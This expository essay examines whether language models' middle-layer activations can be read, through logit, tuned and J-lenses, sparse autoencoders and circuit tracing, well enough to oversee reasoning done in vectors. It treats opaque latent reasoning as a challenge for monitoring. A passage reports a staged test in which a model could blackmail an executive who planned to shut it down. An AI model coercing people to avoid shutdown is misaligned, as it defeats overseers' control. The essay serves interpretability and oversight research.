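# Can the middle layers of language models be read well enough for models to reason without writing text?

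## The question and the background it needs

A large language model is a program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Between reading one token and producing the next, it computes with vectors rather than words. These vectors are lists of several thousand numbers each, and they pass through a stack of layers. But when a model has to reason at length, such as about a proof or faulty software, it writes its reasoning as text and then uses that text as input. Agents, which are systems that use language models to carry out tasks over many steps, do the same.

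A common explanation for this detour is that nobody knows what the vectors in the middle layers mean. In its strongest form, the argument is that developers cannot correct, debug or audit steps they cannot read, so nobody could properly train a model that reasoned in those vectors, or trust it with a task. On this view, agents must therefore think in text.

Zou, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reasoning Agents*, come close to making this whole argument. They describe text as the common medium of today's agents and name two obstacles that keep models which reason in vectors from becoming capable agents. The vectors have no built-in route to tools such as search engines, and people cannot readily interpret them, which makes them hard to supervise in training and hard to audit afterwards. But only the second obstacle concerns opacity, and Zou and colleagues treat both as engineering problems,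 which they set out to solve. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of how agents exchange messages, makes the weaker claim that the field has settled on natural language where people must oversee the result, and on vectors for intermediate signals between agents. This claim is about where people want text, and it assumes that the vectors work.

### From one token to the next

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and the argument from opacity depends on some details of how a transformer works. Given the prompt "The capital of France is", the software first splits the text into tokens and looks each one up in a table called the embedding, which contains a vector for every token in the vocabulary. That vector is the initial value of the residual stream at the token's position. The residual stream is a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to.

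Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, so the stream at "is" can pick up something about "France" and "capital". A small network called an MLP then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the stream, which in principle leaves the earlier contents in place. The vector at one position after one layer is called an activation, or hidden state.

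After the last layer, a final matrix called the unembedding turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, and the software draws one token at random according to them, most likely "Paris". In Zou and colleagues' notation, with $h_t$ for the last hidden state and $W_{out}$ for the unembedding, the next token is $y_{t+1} \sim \mathrm{softmax}(W_{out} h_t)$ and the next input is that token's embedding, $e_{t+1} = \mathrm{Emb}(y_{t+1})$. The new input omits everything in $h_t$ that did not affect the choice of that token.

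The two ends of the stack therefore have a fixed relation to words, because the embedding turns a known token into a vector and the unembedding turns a vector back into a token. The middle layers, between those that take in the current token and those that settle the next one, have no such fixed relation. Training adjusts them in whatever way helps the later layers predict text, and does not require their vectors to match words or any concept a person would recognise. This makes opacity a plausible worry for the middle layers in particular.

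Within one forward pass, information in a transformer moves up through the layers and forward to later positions. Attention in layer 40 can use what layer 39 produced at earlier positions, but layer 10 can't use anything layer 40 produced. The number of layers therefore limits how many dependent steps the model can perform in a row, however long the prompt is. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, an essay on the prospects for reasoning in unreadable vectors, calculates a limit of 470 serial operations for Qwen3-235B, a large open model with 94 layers and five serial operations in each. An ordinary transformer can do a longer serial calculation only by producing tokens and feeding them back in at the first layer.

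### How text comes back in

A chain of thought, reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, uses this return trip. The model writes an intermediate result, the result becomes part of the input, and the next pass through the layers starts from it. *State over Tokens* describes the written tokens as what lets a process persist across computation cycles that are otherwise separate and stateless. The software keeps a cache of activations from earlier positions instead of recomputing them, but the text so far determines what is in that cache, so it saves computation without adding another kind of memory. By the count above, a chain of 1,000 tokens allows up to 470,000 operations in sequence, and the sequence must pass through a written token at least once every 470 operations.

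A token can carry far less information than a residual stream vector. *AI 2027*, a forecast scenario from April 2025, calculates that with a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, one token carries at most $\log_2(100{,}000) \approx 16.6$ bits, roughly the size of a single number in the residual stream. A vector of 4,096 such numbers at 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much. These are capacities, and a model may have no use for most of the vector's. *13 Arguments* counters that tokens might preserve just the distinctions that matter, in which case nothing useful is lost. A hard bottleneck might even help, since the early layers can specialise if they don't have to process everything the last layers had accumulated.

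Agents add a second loop around this one. The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent as a language model that uses tools in a loop to achieve a goal. Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a program that crashes. The model writes some reasoning and then a command. The surrounding software runs the command and appends the output, perhaps an error message, to the transcript. The model reads the longer transcript and writes more reasoning and another command, repeating the process until it stops.

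The outer loop would need text even if people could read every vector perfectly, because compilers, search engines and colleagues all take text. The dispute is about the inner loop, where a model writes sentences that only it will use. Coconut, a 2024 method from Meta, replaces that loop by setting $e_{t+1} = h_t$, which feeds the vector straight back instead of sampling a token and embedding it. Such a system is called a latent reasoning model. Other designs do something similar by running the same layers several times before each token.

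### A premise and an inference

The argument from opacity is that models cannot usefully reason in their middle layers because people cannot read those layers. Researchers need methods of reading the layers to test whether people can read them, but to test whether models can usefully reason there, they need models that reason in vectors, whether or not anyone can follow the reasoning.

The inference is not valid as it stands. A model uses its vectors whenever a later layer computes with something an earlier layer put there, whether or not a person can read them. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out that ordinary transformer layers already compute in hidden states before every token. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) goes further, arguing that even in models that write out their reasoning, the hidden states usually explain the reasoning better than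 the text does. It allows exceptions for tasks that force the work into explicit written steps, and it states what would count against its thesis, such as repeated experiments in which changes to the text had more effect than matched changes to the vectors. Even if that thesis is wrong, the argument from opacity still needs a reason why people's inability to read the vectors would stop a model from reasoning with them.

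Training might connect reading the middle layers with reasoning without text. In *Reasoning Beyond Language*, a survey of reasoning in vectors, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) say that developers find it hard to supervise this process directly because they can't observe it, and that without supervision the sequence of vectors may drift or never develop any structure. But this connection holds only for training that needs someone to specify what each step should be. A developer can also train on the final answer alone, because backpropagation, the usual algorithm for adjusting a network, passes the error back through the intermediate vectors whether or not anyone knows what they mean. Experiments are needed to determine whether that works well enough for long reasoning.

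The other possible meaning of "must" in "agents must think in text" is that oversight requires it. *What is neuralese?*, an essay from September 2026, compares the situation to hiring for a high-stakes job. An employer could interview the candidate, or could rely on a brain scanner and a research team that might one day decode the candidate's intentions from the scans. The essay argues that nobody would give up the interview today, because the scans do not work yet. The argument is much stronger on this reading, but its conclusion is then about what developers should allow, and it leaves open what models can do.

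Language models may also still reason in text for reasons unrelated to the opacity of their middle layers. *AI 2027* guesses that, as of its writing, the leading companies had not adopted vector feedback because the gain in performance was small relative to the added cost of training. When a transformer trains on a sentence, it can process every position at once because the correct input at each position is already known. If each position also needs a vector computed at the previous one, the model must process the positions in order, which leaves expensive hardware idle. Even a perfect translation of every middle layer would not solve this problem. *13 Arguments* adds that the worked reasoning available for training is all in natural language, and no comparable body of reasoning in vectors exists. It also expects text to survive partly because readable reasoning helps customers debug their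 prompts and developers watch for misuse, so opacity may well be part of the explanation, though it is unlikely to be all of it.

### The word "neuralese"

Much of the public argument uses the word "neuralese" for vectors of this kind. Andreas, Dragan and Klein suggested the word in *Translating Neuralese* (2017) for the messages that small game-playing networks learn to send one another. In one of their games, two cars that can't see each other have to cross the same intersection, and they coordinate by exchanging vectors in a code that no person designed. An observer who looks at the numbers cannot tell whether the cars are reporting their coordinates at every moment or only announcing when they enter and leave the intersection.

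By 2025 "neuralese", once used for messages between networks, was also used for the messages a single model passes to itself. *AI 2027* uses it for a model that feeds its residual stream back to its own early layers, and says the name fits because people would probably find such vectors hard to interpret. *13 Arguments* defines neuralese as reasoning in long opaque chains of recurrence. It adopts AI safety researcher Fabien Roger's measure of length, which is the number of heavy serial operations, such as matrix multiplications, that can happen before the information has to pass through a form that people can understand. Roger sets the threshold at 100,000 operations and the essay sets it at 10,000. An ordinary forward pass has only 470, so it doesn't count as neuralese under either threshold, even if nobody can read those operations.

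The word "neuralese" reached the news in September 2026, when a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reuses layers before it writes set off a dispute over whether the model was a step towards neuralese (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Its meaning has since widened again. *Neuralese in plain English* (Baronchelli, 2026) summarises the sense used in a Microsoft safety report of December 2026 as AI reasoning or communication that is hidden from humans or unintelligible to them. That definition includes a coded message in English words but excludes a vector that people have learned to read, whereas the 2017 sense does the reverse. Calling a model's vectors neuralese in the recent sense assumes the premise of the argument from opacity, so "vectors" is the safer word while that premise is in question.

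### What it would take to read "well enough"

Andreas and colleagues also had to decide what makes a translation from vectors into English correct, a choice that comes up again with language models. The meaning of a message can be defined as the belief it produces about the sender's situation or as the action it produces in the receiver. They use a toy case to show that these definitions can conflict. One language has a separate name for each of three shapes, and another has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The receiver has to pull a lever marked large or small according to the size of the shape. "Many" is the most accurate translation of "hexagon", but only "few" makes the receiver pull the right lever, so a translator who considers only the receiver's action will choose a false translation.

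They chose to compare messages by the beliefs they support. The distribution $\beta(z, x_b)$ gives the probabilities that a receiver who sees $x_b$ and gets message $z$ should assign to the sender's possible situations. The score of a translation $z'$ is the average divergence between $\beta(z, x_b)$ and $\beta(z', x_b)$ over the contexts where $z$ occurs. A score of zero means that the two messages always support the same beliefs. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a receiver that acts rationally on its beliefs, they prove that a translation with a score of at most $D$ lowers expected reward by at most $\sqrt{2D}$. A score of 0.005, for example, lowers it by at most 0.1. Preserving beliefs therefore comes close to guaranteeing the right behaviour, but the hexagon example shows that the converse does not hold.

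The middle layers of a language model are a harder case, because they have no separate receiver and there is no agreed list of situations for a vector to describe. Three tests can replace a single score: whether a person can understand the reading, whether changing what was read changes the model's behaviour as the reading predicts, and whether the reading captures nearly everything that matters.

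Suppose a model gets the prompt "The capital of the country where the Louvre stands is", and some method translates a middle-layer vector as "France". The translation fits the prompt, but it may not show how the model reaches its answer, because people can find sense in many things and a vector can contain information the model never uses. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) warns that patterns people can decode from a model's hidden states may be only superficial evidence of reasoning.

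The test of behaviour is stricter. A researcher replaces whatever the method identified as "France" in the vector with the counterpart for "Italy", then lets the remaining layers run. Researchers call such a change an intervention. If the reading was right, the answer should become "Rome". A change to some other answer is not enough, because almost any large enough change to a vector will alter the output.

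A reading can pass both of these tests and still leave out most of what the vector contains. The same vector might also indicate that the model has classified the prompt as part of an examination, and a method that returns only "France" would miss this. Coverage is the hardest property to establish, because finding what one method missed requires some other method. *Reflections on Neuralese* argues that this difficulty is inherent in latent reasoning models, because the vector they feed back keeps information that unembedding and sampling would have discarded, so a translation into tokens cannot capture everything in it.

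A chain of thought in English nearly always makes sense, but as Hashim notes, it does not record everything that happens inside the model, so it would be unfair to require a perfect reading of the middle layers. How complete the reading must be also depends on its purpose. A developer who wants to know where a sum went wrong can use a reading that misses most of the vector, as long as it includes the carried digit. Someone checking whether a model is hiding its intentions needs a much more complete reading, because the hidden aim could be in the part the method misses.

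## Reading middle layers as words from the vocabulary

The unembedding turns vectors into words after the last layer, so the easiest way to read a middle layer is to apply the unembedding there too. Researchers call this kind of method a lens. A lens takes the activation at one token position after one layer and scores every token in the vocabulary, and a person then reads the few highest-scoring tokens. The logit lens, the tuned lens and the J-lens differ in what they do to the activation before unembedding it.

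### The logit lens

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, does nothing to the activation beforehand. With $h_\ell$ for the activation after layer $\ell$, $W_U$ for the unembedding and $\mathrm{norm}$ for the rescaling that models apply just before it, the formula is

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)).$$

This is the next-token prediction the model would make if every layer above $\ell$ added nothing. Layers add to the residual stream instead of overwriting it, so this is often a good approximation of the model's final prediction when $\ell$ is near the last layer.

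*J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, tries the method on Gemma-3-4b, a small, downloadable Google model with 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers shown, the top tokens were words like "been", "not" and "a", which could come next but are unrelated to spiders. "Spider" and "legs" appeared after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. "Spider" isn't in the prompt and makes no sense as the next word, so it looks like an intermediate step toward "eight".

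The lens tends to fail at layers further from the output. A middle layer may store "spider" along a different direction from the one the unembedding associates with that word, and the lens then returns gibberish even though the layer contains the concept.

### The tuned lens, and why it skips ahead

The tuned lens tries to correct for this by learning a translation for each layer. It fits a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$,

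$$\text{tuned lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)),$$

and training adjusts both until the result matches the model's own final prediction as closely as possible.

That training target makes intermediate steps harder to see. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), the Anthropic paper that introduced the J-lens, compared the three lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its layer numbers are percentages of the model's depth. One prompt required the model to work out "Mars" in order to reach the answer "red". The J-lens ranked "color" first in the lower middle layers, then "Mars" and then "red" higher up. The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red", but below layer 58 it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 onward.

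Gurnee and colleagues explain this by saying that the tuned lens predicts the output too well. An early activation may contain enough clues to guess what kind of token the answer will be, and a map trained to predict the output will use those clues to produce the most likely token of that kind at every layer. On a line of poetry, it produced whitespace because a line break came next. The intermediate words sometimes still appeared lower in the list. In the earliest layers, the fitted matrix was close to the identity, and nearly all of the lens's advantage over the logit lens came from $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input, so the improvement in prediction at those layers reveals almost nothing about the activation.

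The tuned lens agreed with the model's final output more than both other lenses did at every depth, which is what it is trained to do. The J-lens agreed least through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues count this low agreement in the J-lens's favour, because someone who wants to know how a model reached an answer already has the answer, and an early guess at it only hides the steps that led there.

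### The J-lens

The J-lens replaces the trained map with a measurement. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Here it records, for a small change to each number in a middle-layer vector, how much each number in a final-layer vector would change. Gurnee and colleagues ran the model on 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, drawn from material like its training data. For each layer they used backpropagation to compute the effect of the activation at a position $t$ on the final vector at that position and at every later position $t'$. Then they averaged over positions and texts, which left one square matrix per layer. With $z_{t'}$ for the final vector at position $t'$, the matrix is

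$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{texts},\; t \le t'}{\mathrm{mean}} \; \frac{\partial z_{t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}.$$

To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and unembed the result:

$$\text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)).$$

Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix gives back the logit lens. (For Sonnet 4.5 the default J-lens actually stops one layer short of the last, because including the last layer sometimes added noise to the readings.)

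The averaging matters because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes a direction's general tendency to make the model produce some word with effects specific to that prompt. If the prompt is a question about how many legs the web-spinning animal has, strengthening "spider" in the vector will raise the score of "8". In a passage about phobias or cobwebs, the same change would raise the scores of other words. Averaging over a thousand unrelated texts should mostly remove these prompt-specific effects and leave the effect the direction has nearly everywhere, which is to make the word "spider" more likely at some point in the text that follows.

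It also matters that the J-lens considers later words, not just the next one. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited from outside researchers. Models look up "basketball" at the token "Jordan", before the sentence mentions a sport. "Basketball" is a poor guess for the word right after "Jordan" but a good guess for some later word, so a method that considers only the next token will tend to miss it. Nanda thinks that considering later words accounts for most of the J-lens's measured lead over the logit lens, because versions restricted to one position did only slightly better than the logit lens in Anthropic's tests.

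He also explains why slopes should work better than a fitted prediction. A regression estimates what the final layer will contain when the vector contains "basketball", so it includes everything that usually follows from basketball. A Jacobian estimates the effect of adding infinitesimally more "basketball", which is too little to set off further processing.

This can't be the whole story, though. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, apply an old result from statistics, Stein's identity, to the J-lens. Let $f$ be the function from a middle-layer activation $h$ to the average of the final vectors at that position and after it. If activations followed a Gaussian distribution, then

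$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1},$$

and the right-hand side is exactly the slope that a least-squares regression on the same target would find. In that case averaging infinitesimal effects and fitting a prediction would give the same matrix, skipping and all. Real activations aren't Gaussian, as Gurnee and colleagues note. So the J-lens's better record on intermediate steps has to come from that departure, from its use of later positions, or from the tuned lens's constant term and its training on next-token predictions.

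### Three sums in one pass

The clearest example of a lens tracking a calculation is in arithmetic. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", and the model correctly answered 49 without writing out any steps. The calculation has three steps: 4 + 17 = 21, 21 * 2 = 42, and 42 + 7 = 49. At the last token of the prompt, they recorded the rank of "21", "42" and "49" in the J-lens list at each layer.

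All three numbers were absent from the list through about the first third of the layers, then rose together until they separated around layer 71. "21" reached the top first, "42" about eight layers later, and "49" only in the final layers, which is the order the sum requires. An experiment that altered the activations pointed to the same depths.

The timing is coarse because Gurnee and colleagues sampled 25 layers and spread them over the 0–100 scale, so a gap of eight is only about two readings. Nanda finds the result compelling but notes that the sampling makes it hard to tell how sharply the steps are divided. He gives more weight to a cross-check in the same paper, in which the researchers built vectors for the numbers from differences between average activations, without the J-lens, and found them active in the same bands of layers.

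In another test, the model had to copy out a sentence about a painting while silently working out $3^2 - 2$. Partway through the word "crookedly", the J-lens list showed "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine" and then "seven" in successively later layers, and finally the rest of the word being copied in the last layers. None of the calculation was in the text. These readings support the claim that ordinary models already carry out short chains of steps in their middle layers, with each step depending on the one before, which the argument from opacity tends to leave out. They also show that people can follow such a chain, at least when they know in advance which numbers to look for.

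Gurnee and colleagues systematically compared the J-lens, the logit lens and the tuned lens on six sets of prompts, each with an intermediate concept that they knew in advance and that was in neither the prompt nor the answer. They counted a success whenever the concept was among the top $k$ tokens at any layer. The J-lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small for two-step factual questions and word association, and large for translation, order of operations, rhyme and misspelled words. The tuned lens came last, and recovered almost nothing on association and rhyme. The J-lens beat both alternatives even when it was averaged over as few as ten texts.

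The comparison measures how often a lens finds a word that the researchers know should be there, but not how often the other highly ranked words are wrong. An auditor without a list of expected words needs that second figure at least as much. Nanda expects many false positives and would like to see data on their rate.

### The J-space and how much it covers

The rows of the matrix $W_U J_\ell$ are the J-lens vectors, one direction in the residual stream for each token in the vocabulary. A token's score in the list depends mostly on how far the activation points along its vector. Since the vocabulary has many more tokens than the stream has dimensions, some combination of J-lens vectors can reproduce almost any activation, and usually many can. Describing an activation as a combination of J-lens vectors is therefore informative only if the number of vectors is limited.

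Gurnee and colleagues impose such a limit. They define the J-space at a layer as the set of vectors that are combinations of at most $k$ J-lens vectors $v_i$ with no negative weights,

$$\mathcal{J}_k = \Big\{ \sum_{i \in S} a_i v_i \;:\; |S| \le k,\ a_i \ge 0 \Big\},$$

and they usually set $k$ to no more than 25. Despite its name this isn't a space in the ordinary mathematical sense, because the sum of two of its members may need up to 50 directions and so fall outside it. Any activation splits into the nearest point in the J-space and a remainder.

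Gurnee and colleagues got the number 25 by rebuilding activations out of J-lens vectors, adding one at a time until the next vector improved the match no more than a random direction would have. The median number of vectors levelled off at around 25 in the middle layers and was close to zero in the first third of the layers.

With that many vectors, the J-space part accounted for at most 10% of the variance of the activations (how much they differ from one position to another), beyond what an equal number of random directions explained. *J-Space* rightly warns against treating this as a share of the model's dimensions or information, since a small part of a vector can matter a good deal. Gurnee and colleagues' interventions suggest that this part matters for multi-step reasoning. But at least nine tenths of the variance is outside what the J-lens lists. A second decomposition method suggests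 that much of the remainder is low-level information, such as syntax, though this describes only the typical contents and other things could be there too.

Twenty-five directions can also represent fewer than 25 ideas. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, in their part of the commentary, suspected that the count was too high because several tokens can name facets of one thing. An experiment with lists of 80 words supports this. When the words were unrelated, only about six of the words read so far appeared among the top 25 tokens at a given comma across all the middle layers, and only one or two at any single layer. When the words all belonged to one category, nearly the whole list appeared after the first few items, including words the model hadn't reached yet. After "shark" alone, the readings included "whale", "fish" and "submarine". Finding "whale" in the readings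 therefore doesn't show that the text has mentioned one.

"J-space" already has other meanings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, uses it for the range of layers where the lens works best. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, use it for the geometry of all the J-lens vectors together. The 10% figure applies only to the sparse set.

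### The unreadable first third

In roughly the first third of the layers, the J-lens gives noise. On Sonnet 4.5, sensible readings start around layer 38 and continue until about layer 92, where the lens's list of words turns into a prediction of the next token. Either the early layers contain little that words could describe, or they contain describable content in a form that this lens can't read.

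Yan and colleagues give a reason to doubt the lens, which relies on two approximations. It treats the rest of the network as linear, and it uses an average of slopes in place of the best linear map. They measured the error from each approximation at each layer of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and found that both errors were smaller in layers closer to the output. The lens is therefore least accurate in the early layers, where it produces noise.

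Gurnee and colleagues have some evidence that the model also changes at that depth. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a blend of the embeddings of two countries. As they changed the blend, the activation in the early layers moved smoothly from one country to the other. From around layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This measurement didn't use the J-lens, so the boundary isn't merely an artefact of the method. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know whether the layers below the boundary contain concepts that a better method could read. Until someone finds out, a clean J-lens reading covers only the upper two thirds of the model.

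### What a list of words leaves out

The J-lens can only name concepts that have their own token. In a transcript about blackmail, it returned "black", and "prompt injection" appeared as two separate entries that a reader had to put together. On a question whose hidden intermediate step was photosynthesis, its closest output was "phot". Many models also split numbers into digits, so those models have no J-lens vector for 21.

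Gurnee and colleagues tried to get around this with a method called a template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote short passages that led up to the word without using it. The researchers averaged the model's activations at the ends of those passages, subtracted the average for the other words, and corrected for directions in which activations vary a lot. As the length of the hidden concept grew from one token to four, the J-lens's success fell sharply, while the template lens's stayed about the same. But the template lens sometimes skips to the answer as the tuned lens does, perhaps because it too is fitted to what the model is about to output. Someone also has to choose its vocabulary beforehand.

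The average of slopes is crude. Yan and colleagues found that a small fraction of position pairs accounts for most of the effects being averaged. When they built the lens from only the strongest 20% of pairs, the number of places where a known intermediate concept appeared in the top ten rose from 18.7 to 22.1 per prompt, averaged over six tasks, though this lens did slightly worse on factual questions with several steps. With only the strongest 1% of pairs, the number fell to 16.5. Nanda regards the J-lens as one of several possible approximations, not a canonical one, and expects it to miss some concepts and distort others.

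Even an accurate list of words leaves out how the words relate, whether any are negated, and whether they belong to a plan or a worry. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from the thought that spiders have eight legs, or from a doubt about whether they do. This matters most when the words are alarming. In a staged scenario, Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant that had found material it could use to blackmail an executive who was about to shut it down. Just before the model began its reply, the J-lens list contained "leverage", "threatening", "assassination", "murder" and "solution". Gurnee and colleagues interpret the readings as the model considering coercion. The same words would fit a model that had recognised the opportunity for blackmail and was about to refuse, and in 180 unaltered runs it never attempted blackmail. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" had appeared earlier in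 the prompt. The list is a good reason to investigate, but it isn't enough to determine which interpretation is correct.

Gurnee and colleagues report that most positions in the middle layers give recognisable words, but some don't. They haven't worked out whether these exceptions are noise, concepts without a one-token name, or content that people fail to recognise.

### Other models, other laboratories

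Most of this evidence comes from Claude models, whose activations outsiders can't inspect. But the method is public, and several groups have tried it on open-weight models.

*J-Space* reran the spider prompt on Gemma-3-4b with the J-lens. "Spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first at layers 22 to 24, several layers earlier than with the logit lens. Words for body parts, such as "legs" and "claws", then replaced it at the top. This is only one prompt, but the result matches the pattern Gurnee and colleagues describe.

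Nanda and two of his research scholars attempted a fuller replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, with a lens built from 25 texts. The tests on translation and misspelled words worked. Nanda judged that word association worked too, despite low scores, because the task allowed only one correct answer. The result for two-step factual questions was ambiguous. The J-lens vector for the intermediate concept had an effect, but the vector for the final answer had a larger one, so the test couldn't show that the model was going through the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy, with pairs like France and Paris whose vectors are already closely related. The rhyme and arithmetic tests failed outright. He allows that experimenter error or a weaker model could explain this, and either is plausible, but his group did not reproduce the sequence of 21, 42 and 49 on the one outside model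 where it tried arithmetic.

Qwen has single tokens for some whole Chinese phrases. The same group found that one meaning "what does it mean" appeared in the readings on ambiguous sentences, such as puns, crossword clues and lines of verse that at first look like prose. The token appeared less when added text made the context clear. An English vocabulary might have concealed this, so how much a person can read with this lens seems to depend partly on which phrases the tokenizer includes.

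Murphy and Brostow computed J-lens vectors for 45 open-weight language, vision and multimodal models. For each pair of language models from different families, they measured how consistently words with similar vectors in one model also have similar vectors in the other, on a scale where unrelated models score about 0 and a perfect match scores 1. The average rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 near the top. The unembeddings alone score 0.64, so much of the agreement is present without the Jacobian. The result makes it unlikely that the J-lens vectors are peculiar to Claude. It is weaker evidence that the words the lens lists for a particular activation are the right ones.

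Building and using a lens takes fairly little compute. Nanda's group built one for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters from four texts in about an hour on eight GPUs, and it seemed to do reasonably well, though they didn't check it closely. Using a finished lens takes one matrix multiplication per layer before the unembedding, which is little enough compute to run it over many transcripts and flag some for review. Nanda thinks the J-lens is best suited to that sort of work, where investigators use it to form hypotheses about odd behaviour that they then have to confirm by other means.

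### Presence, absence and use

A word's absence from the J-lens readings is weak evidence that the model lacks the information. When Claude continues a passage with line breaks at a fixed width, it has to track the length of the current line, and it breaks lines at about the right column. In one such passage, Gurnee and colleagues found no number tokens in the J-lens readings. When they asked the model how long a line was, numbers appeared at twenty positions in the same passage. The model had already been using the length, in a form that the J-lens did not pick up until the task required stating it as a number.

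A word's presence in the list also doesn't show that the model uses it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares an unused word to a scoreboard, which records a game without affecting it. If "soccer" tops the list just before the model outputs "soccer", that part of the vector may have caused the output, or it may only reflect a choice made elsewhere.

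In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) trained 482 lenses for LLaMA-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, covering the outputs of attention and MLPs as well as the residual stream. They found that the components where a behaviour was most visible were not always those where changing the activation had the most effect on it.

In one of Anthropic's tests on Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens readings revealed little about which information the model was using. The model read a passage in Spanish and then had to name the language, answer a question that depended on the language, or continue writing. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens lists about equally often in all three tasks. Gurnee and colleagues had to replace "Spanish" with "French" to discover that only the first two tasks relied on that part of the vector.

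## Reading middle layers as features and as sentences

Researchers have tried two main ways to read more from an activation than a list of tokens. They either learn a new set of directions from the activations and then work out what each direction means, or they train a language model to describe an activation in sentences.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

According to the superposition hypothesis, a language model stores each concept as a direction in activation space, called a feature. These directions overlap slightly, so concepts share the numbers in a vector. This would explain how a model with 4,000 numbers per vector can store far more than 4,000 concepts, as it seems to do. If each concept had its own number, the model could store only 4,000.

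A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, but three directions fit at 120 degrees to one another. A vector of length 1 along any of them has a component of −0.5 along each of the others, so a later layer that ignores negative values will detect only the right feature. This works as long as the model uses one of the three at a time. In thousands of dimensions, a huge number of directions can be nearly at right angles, so a model can represent many more features than there are numbers in the vector if only a few are active at once. But someone reading the vector will find that each number is a mixture of many features.

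A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate them. It converts an activation $h$ into a long list of feature strengths $f_i$, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation by adding up one learned direction $d_i$ for each feature in use:

$$\hat h = b + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i, \qquad f_i(h) \ge 0.$$

A common training objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(h).$$

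The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation, and the sum is a penalty for using features. A larger $\lambda$ gives shorter lists of features, which are easier to read but rebuild the activation less accurately. The result resembles the J-space decomposition, except that the directions come from training instead of from the vocabulary.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this objective does not reward directions that people can understand. After training, a person or a language model reads the passages where a direction is most active, writes a label for what they have in common, and checks whether the label predicts the direction's activity in other text. A label can pass that check because it describes something that often accompanies the real concept, and it may then fail when the data change.

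Part of each activation also gets no label. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic reported that their autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet used fewer than 300 features per token and explained at least 65% of the variance in activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

Sensible labels are weaker evidence than they appear. Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. (The title refers to a brain-scanning study whose standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.) They want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives, and a random network is an obvious one.

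### From features to circuits

Circuit tracing tries to show how features in earlier layers produce features in later layers and then the output, which a list of the features present at one point in the model can't show. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a substitute network that imitates the model's MLPs with sparse, labelled features, and calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. In the resulting attribution graph, "Dallas" led to "Texas", which helped produce "Austin".

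The graph describes the substitute, and the original model may work differently. To test the explanation, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas feature and put a California feature in its place, and the original model's output changed to "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld consider this the best standard available because the result could have refuted the explanation. They add that the altered features still come from the substitute, so the test reduces reliance on the substitute but doesn't eliminate it.

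It also takes a lot of human work for each prompt, and often doesn't produce satisfying insight. Lindsey and colleagues reported such insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, but they chose the prompts and judged what counted as insight themselves.

### The return to single neurons

Circuit tracing needs a substitute for the model's own parts because researchers had largely given up on reading them. Each MLP contains units called neurons, and each neuron adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. Many neurons respond to inputs that seem unrelated instead of having one meaning, and Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding. In that study of a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

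Several papers from 2026 challenge that conclusion. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders do, and built a circuit-tracing method that works directly on the neurons.

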